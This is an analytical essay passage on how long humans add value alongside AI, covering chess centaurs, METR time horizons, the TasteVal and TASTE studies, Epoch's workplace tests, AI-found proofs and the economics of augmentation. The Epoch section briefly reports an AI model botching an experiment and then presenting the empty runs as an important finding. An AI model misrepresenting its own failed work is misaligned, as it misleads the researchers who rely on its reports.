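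Having an AI available does not make up for lost skill when the AI is wrong. Suppose an AI gives 90 correct answers out of 100 and its user never overrules a correct one. A user who corrects six of the ten mistakes ends up with 96 correct answers, but only 92 if lost skill means they correct just two. Shen and Tamkin's quiz matters in practice because the AI group fell furthest behind on debugging (InfoQ, 2026), the skill programmers need to find errors in an AI's code.

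Clark and Chalmers's conditions also exclude much of this use. They required Otto to have the notebook constantly at hand, to find information in it easily and to accept that information automatically. They also suggested, less confidently, that he must have consciously endorsed the information earlier. A programmer who has to check an AI's code can't accept it automatically and hasn't already endorsed it. The AI is then more like a colleague whose work needs reviewing than a part of the programmer's memory.

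The thesis still corrects the common mistake of judging someone who will always have AI by a surprise exam without it. A test of the person and AI together could include cases where the AI is wrong without warning. This would show whether the person had lost the skills needed to check the AI, without counting the loss of skills that no longer matter. Such a test would suit an experienced programmer better than a child learning fractions, who will need the concept later to understand algebra.

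Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, go further and argue that AI should count as part of the self. They also worry about lost skills, but blame "unstructured delegation" rather than delegation itself. They propose rules for the partnership, such as requiring the AI to justify its answers and signal its uncertainty. Tong similarly wants people to internalise AI, but lists the gradual loss of skill among the reasons people and AI perform worse together than hoped.

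Better judgement by users would probably not be enough. The chess players understood that asking for too much help would hurt their play, and one told the researchers that the button "won't win me games against humans later on". Their requests still rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. When asked about future training, 40% of the players who had the button said they would prefer no tips at all.

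## How long people add value, from chess to autonomous agents, 1998 to 2026

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov tried a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer throughout the game. He called it Advanced Chess, and it let players leave the calculation to the machine and concentrate on strategy. Kasparov played the first match in León, Spain, against the Bulgarian grandmaster Veselin Topalov.

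In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, Kasparov (2010) described drawing 3–3 with Topalov when both men used computers, a month after beating him 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess. He thought the machines had cancelled out his advantage in calculation, which is plausible, though six games are not many. No computer played alone in the match, so it can't show whether either man and his computer played better together than the computer would have alone.

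A "freestyle" tournament on the website Playchess in 2005 came closer to a test, because people and computers could enter in any combination. According to Kasparov, strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a purpose-built chess supercomputer. Several groups of grandmasters also entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398), won using three computers at once. By the usual rating formula, Cramton without a computer could expect about one point from 100 games against a grandmaster rated 2500.

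Kasparov credited the amateurs' skill at getting their computers to look deeply into the right positions. He concluded that a weak player with a machine and a "better process" could beat both a strong computer alone and a strong player who used a machine badly. Engelbart likewise thought methods and training mattered as much as the equipment.

Kasparov's explanation of the amateurs' victory is his own interpretation. Nobody tested it by having the grandmasters try the amateurs' method or by giving the amateurs a worse one. Winning a single tournament also usually takes some luck, and an account that starts from the winners leaves out any team that used the same method and lost.

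### When the engine is much stronger

Ciancarini and Pareschi cite a broader study by Krakowski and colleagues (2023), which compared ordinary chess tournaments with tournaments for engines (chess programs) and for "centaurs" (people playing with engines). It found that once strong engines took part, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at choosing, configuring and tuning the engines mattered more.

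Ciancarini and Pareschi infer that what people can usefully contribute changes as machines improve. They call the limit of this contribution a "dynamic complementarity boundary". When an engine is much stronger than its user, the user has many more chances to spoil its moves than to improve them. Suppose an engine chooses correctly on 99 moves out of 100. Even if the user always finds the right move when the engine is wrong, the pair will do better than the engine alone only if the user is more than 99 times as likely to overrule the engine when it is wrong as when it is right.

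Real chess is more forgiving, because many positions have several equally good moves. A person can also contribute without overruling the engine, such as by deciding which lines it should examine for longer. It is uncertain whether this still helps a top engine. Ciancarini and Pareschi mapped 84 recent chess studies, and only seven of them measured synergy or complementarity.

In correspondence chess, players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use engines, but the results don't show whether people add a little to the engines' play or nothing. Nearly every game in recent world championship finals has ended in a draw, and no engines enter by themselves for comparison. If a person's help raised the chance of winning a game from 2% to 3% and cut the chance of losing from 2% to 1%, it would take about 380 games to distinguish that benefit from luck. A championship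 final gives each player fewer than 20 games and takes about two years.

Chess also suits machines unusually well, because its rules define success and a program can learn what works by playing millions of games. In most other work, somebody has to decide what a good result is.

### Long tasks with checkable answers

By late 2026 AI agents were doing much longer tasks alone. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The figure had been about an hour in March 2025 and was now doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested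 on coding and optimisation.

A model with a horizon of 27 hours fails half the time on tasks that take people that long, so the figure does not mean that an employer can leave it alone with more than three days' work. The human times are also uncertain. In an earlier version of the test, METR (2026) measured how long people took on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. Most of the human times in the November version were also estimates, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

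Models did worse when METR's tasks required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported that METR asked models to design evaluations its own researchers could use, and that the staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models probably do worse on judgement tasks because developers train them by rewarding success, which is easiest when a program can check the answer. But METR had few of these tasks, and models were improving on them. Faisal notes that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model had been clearly below it.

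The investor and author Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argued that METR's trend greatly overstates what AI can do in real jobs, using data that OpenAI and Google had published about work inside their companies. Models succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine hours and six hours.

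The difference is large, though some of it may come from the comparison itself. Naam estimated the METR figures from the models' scores on a general index of capability, and employees give models different kinds of tasks than METR does. A model may also fail at an office task it could have done because it lacked a file or misunderstood what a colleague wanted. A person who can supply the file or explain the request then adds a good deal.

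### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Licklider reserved forming hypotheses and judging results for people. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI on such work in *TasteVal*. For each of eight problems in AI research, a model or a human expert proposed experiments in words and drew conclusions from the results. A separate AI agent wrote and ran the code for both, so programming skill gave neither an advantage. Each attempt had 40 hours of computing on a single chip. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt on each problem as the standard.

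They scored the attempts by how efficiently they used computing time:

compute multiplier = computing time the expert needed ÷ computing time the model needed

Both times are for reaching the same result. Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37, so it needed less than half the expert's computing time. Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier had doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of computing time, had doubled only about every 15 months.

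The experts still did some things better. The best of them first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check its results. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring rule on four of the problems, the multipliers of two older Claude models fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a component absent from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

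TasteVal lacks one of the three scores needed to measure synergy, the score for an expert and an AI working together, because the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. An expert who checked whether results were due to chance while Opus 5.5 proposed the experiments might have outscored either one working alone. TasteVal also did not test the choice of research problem.

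In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) came closer to testing the choice of problem. They asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, and compared the answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 agreed with those preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. With a margin of error of about ten points, the model's score was barely distinguishable from the 50% expected from guessing. However, a model that recognized merits the researchers had missed would also score badly, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which would have worked.

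### Work to an employee's standard

The research group Epoch AI tested models on its own ordinary work, such as designing graphics and planning research. A score of 100% meant the result was as good as the group would expect from an employee. In October 2026 the best two models averaged 65%. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) counted that as a failure, since someone would still have to find and correct every mistake. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented the empty runs as an important finding about those models.

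A second round tested newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general capability. The models tended to reuse existing ideas and keep their first attempt, and they preferred their own work to better work by people.

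This is good evidence that people still improve AI's output in this kind of office. It is weaker evidence of how long they will continue to do so, because Epoch drops tasks that AI has mastered. In October it removed a basic chart-making task after Fable 5.1 began producing acceptable charts on most first attempts, and the group now partly automates that step. If Epoch keeps dropping such tasks, the remaining ones will always make people look necessary, even while people do a shrinking share of the work.

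### Mathematics

Specialists can take years to find a mathematical proof, but a computer can check one written in a formal language. According to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, on 18 October 2026, and a version in the proof-checking language Lean followed the next day. In December, as GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major problem in topology. The main result also has a proof in Lean.

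People had chosen these problems and developed most of the mathematics around them. But when a model finds a proof and a program verifies it, nobody needs a mathematician to make that proof more reliable. People are still needed to decide which questions matter and to understand the answers, which Engelbart would have counted as part of the result.

That may not support as many careers. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results. The survey measured expectations rather than job losses, and worried people may have been more likely to reply. Still, young mathematicians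 may lose career prospects even if AI helps established ones do better work.

### Whether people improve the result or ought to decide

People who expect humans to have a lasting role often argue both that humans improve the results and that humans should have the authority to decide. A doctor may make an AI's diagnoses more accurate, and it may also be right for a doctor to decide regardless of the effect on accuracy. Experiments can disprove only the claim that humans improve the results.

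Private information supports the first. A nurse may know that a patient isn't taking the tablets on the chart, just as some people in Hemmer and colleagues' experiment had a photograph of the house that the AI lacked. The advantage lasts only until someone gives the AI the same information. It might be better for people to do that and let the AI decide, since people with useful information also overrule good advice. But some knowledge is hard to put into words, as Cooley and Rosenbrock stressed, and some people will not want to share theirs, so they may have to stay involved.

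Comparative advantage is a different kind of argument, since it applies even if AI is better at everything. It comes from the economist David Ricardo, who used it in 1817 to explain trade between countries. What matters is how much of one kind of work each party gives up to do another. Suppose an AI system and a person can both analyse data and write reports:

| | Analyses per hour | Reports per hour | Analyses given up per report |
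|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 100 | 50 | 2 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

The person should write reports. They can finish two in an hour, which saves the AI 2.4 minutes, enough time for four more analyses. Total output rises even though the person is worse at both tasks.

But an employer will not pay more for an hour of the person's work than 2.4 minutes of the AI system would cost. If the system costs $10 an hour, that limit is 40 cents. Noah Smith (2024) argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* that wages could stay high because computing power is limited and will have more valuable uses. If demand pushed the system's price up to $10,000 an hour, the limit would rise to $400.

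The argument therefore depends on the price of computing, and present prices are discouraging for workers. An attempt at a TasteVal problem cost $282 on average with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert, and both figures include computing. Comparative advantage also gives no reason for people and AI to work closely together, since in the example they do separate jobs and neither improves the other's work.

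Setting goals falls partly under each claim. Choosing a promising research problem is a skill, and AI may come to do it better than people. Deciding whether to accept severe side effects for a few more months of life is different, because the answer depends on what the patient wants. An AI might predict the choice accurately, but the patient would still have a reason to make it. People's role in setting goals of this kind should outlast Licklider's interim, though it may need little labour. A few directors could set the goals of a company in which AI did everything else, but they would have little real authority if they couldn't understand what the AI was doing.

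Accountability is mostly about who should decide. A person can explain a decision, apologise for it or lose a licence over it. But having a person decide may lower accuracy, as it did by four percentage points in the hotel-review experiment. A society might accept that loss in a courtroom but not in a cancer clinic. The person also needs real control over the decision. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) described how people can take the blame for failures of automated systems over which they had little control. Someone who approves 500 AI decisions an hour is in that position. Accountability does not always require a person in every decision, because companies can be liable for their products without having someone approve each result.

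### The Turing Trap

Governments and researchers may be able to prolong people's usefulness if it depends partly on what developers build. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson made that case in *The Turing Trap* (2022). The title refers to Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether its written answers could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argued that AI which imitates people tends to replace them, so workers lose the power to bargain for a share of what the machines produce. Wealth and political influence then pass to whoever owns the technology, and people who cannot escape this situation are in the trap. If AI instead lets people do new things, employers still need them, and workers keep some of their bargaining power.

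Brynjolfsson also thought augmentation would create more value. He imagined an inventor in ancient Greece automating all the work people did then. Everyone would have had more leisure but still no vaccines or aircraft, because most progress comes from doing things that nobody could do before.

In his view, three groups have too much incentive to automate. Researchers like to match human performance because it gives them a clear target. Managers find it easier to replace a worker within an existing process than to redesign the process. Governments tax labour more heavily than capital. In the United States, the top federal rate was 37% on wages and 20% on long-term capital gains, which lowered the cost of a machine relative to a worker.

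Brynjolfsson wanted to remove the bias in favour of automation, not to stop automation. Equalising taxes would remove some of that bias even if nobody could tell which inventions augment people. Steering the technology is harder, because the same program often both augments people and replaces them. If a tool lets each translator do twice as much and customers order only 50% more, there is work for a quarter fewer translators.

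Automating one person's task can also augment other people. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2023) argued in *Do We Want Less Automation?* that machines which take over an expert's task may open the work to people without the expertise. London taxi drivers, for instance, spend years memorising the streets, but satellite navigation lets almost any driver find the way. A policy that protected the taxi drivers' skill would have kept other drivers out of the work.

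The argument about bargaining power also assumes that augmentation remains possible. Once an AI does better alone than with a person, a company that keeps people involved has higher costs and worse results than a competitor that does not. Taxes could narrow that difference, but they would have to grow as the AI improved.

### Testing people and AI together

In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) observed that most tests of AI exclude people, and called for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. Developers compete for high scores on published tests, so joint tests should encourage them to build systems that help their users. Such tests could also measure qualities that matter only when someone is using the system, such as whether its explanations are clear.

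However, a joint score does not always favour augmentation. Suppose one AI scores 95% alone and 95% with a person who accepts everything, while another scores 80% alone and 90% with a person. The first wins the joint test although its user adds nothing. Ranking the systems by synergy would favour the second, but a developer could then improve a system's rank by making its AI worse on its own. Publishing all three scores would at least show buyers what the person adds.

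Joint tests are also expensive, and each needs new participants, because someone who has already solved a problem can't attempt it afresh. Jaffe and Sherburn ran about 950 attempts by 20 models. Adding a person to each would have cost more than $8 million, based on what their human attempts cost. A more affordable test would have another 24 experts work with Opus 5.5 on the same eight problems. It would cost about $220,000 and provide the joint score that TasteVal lacks.
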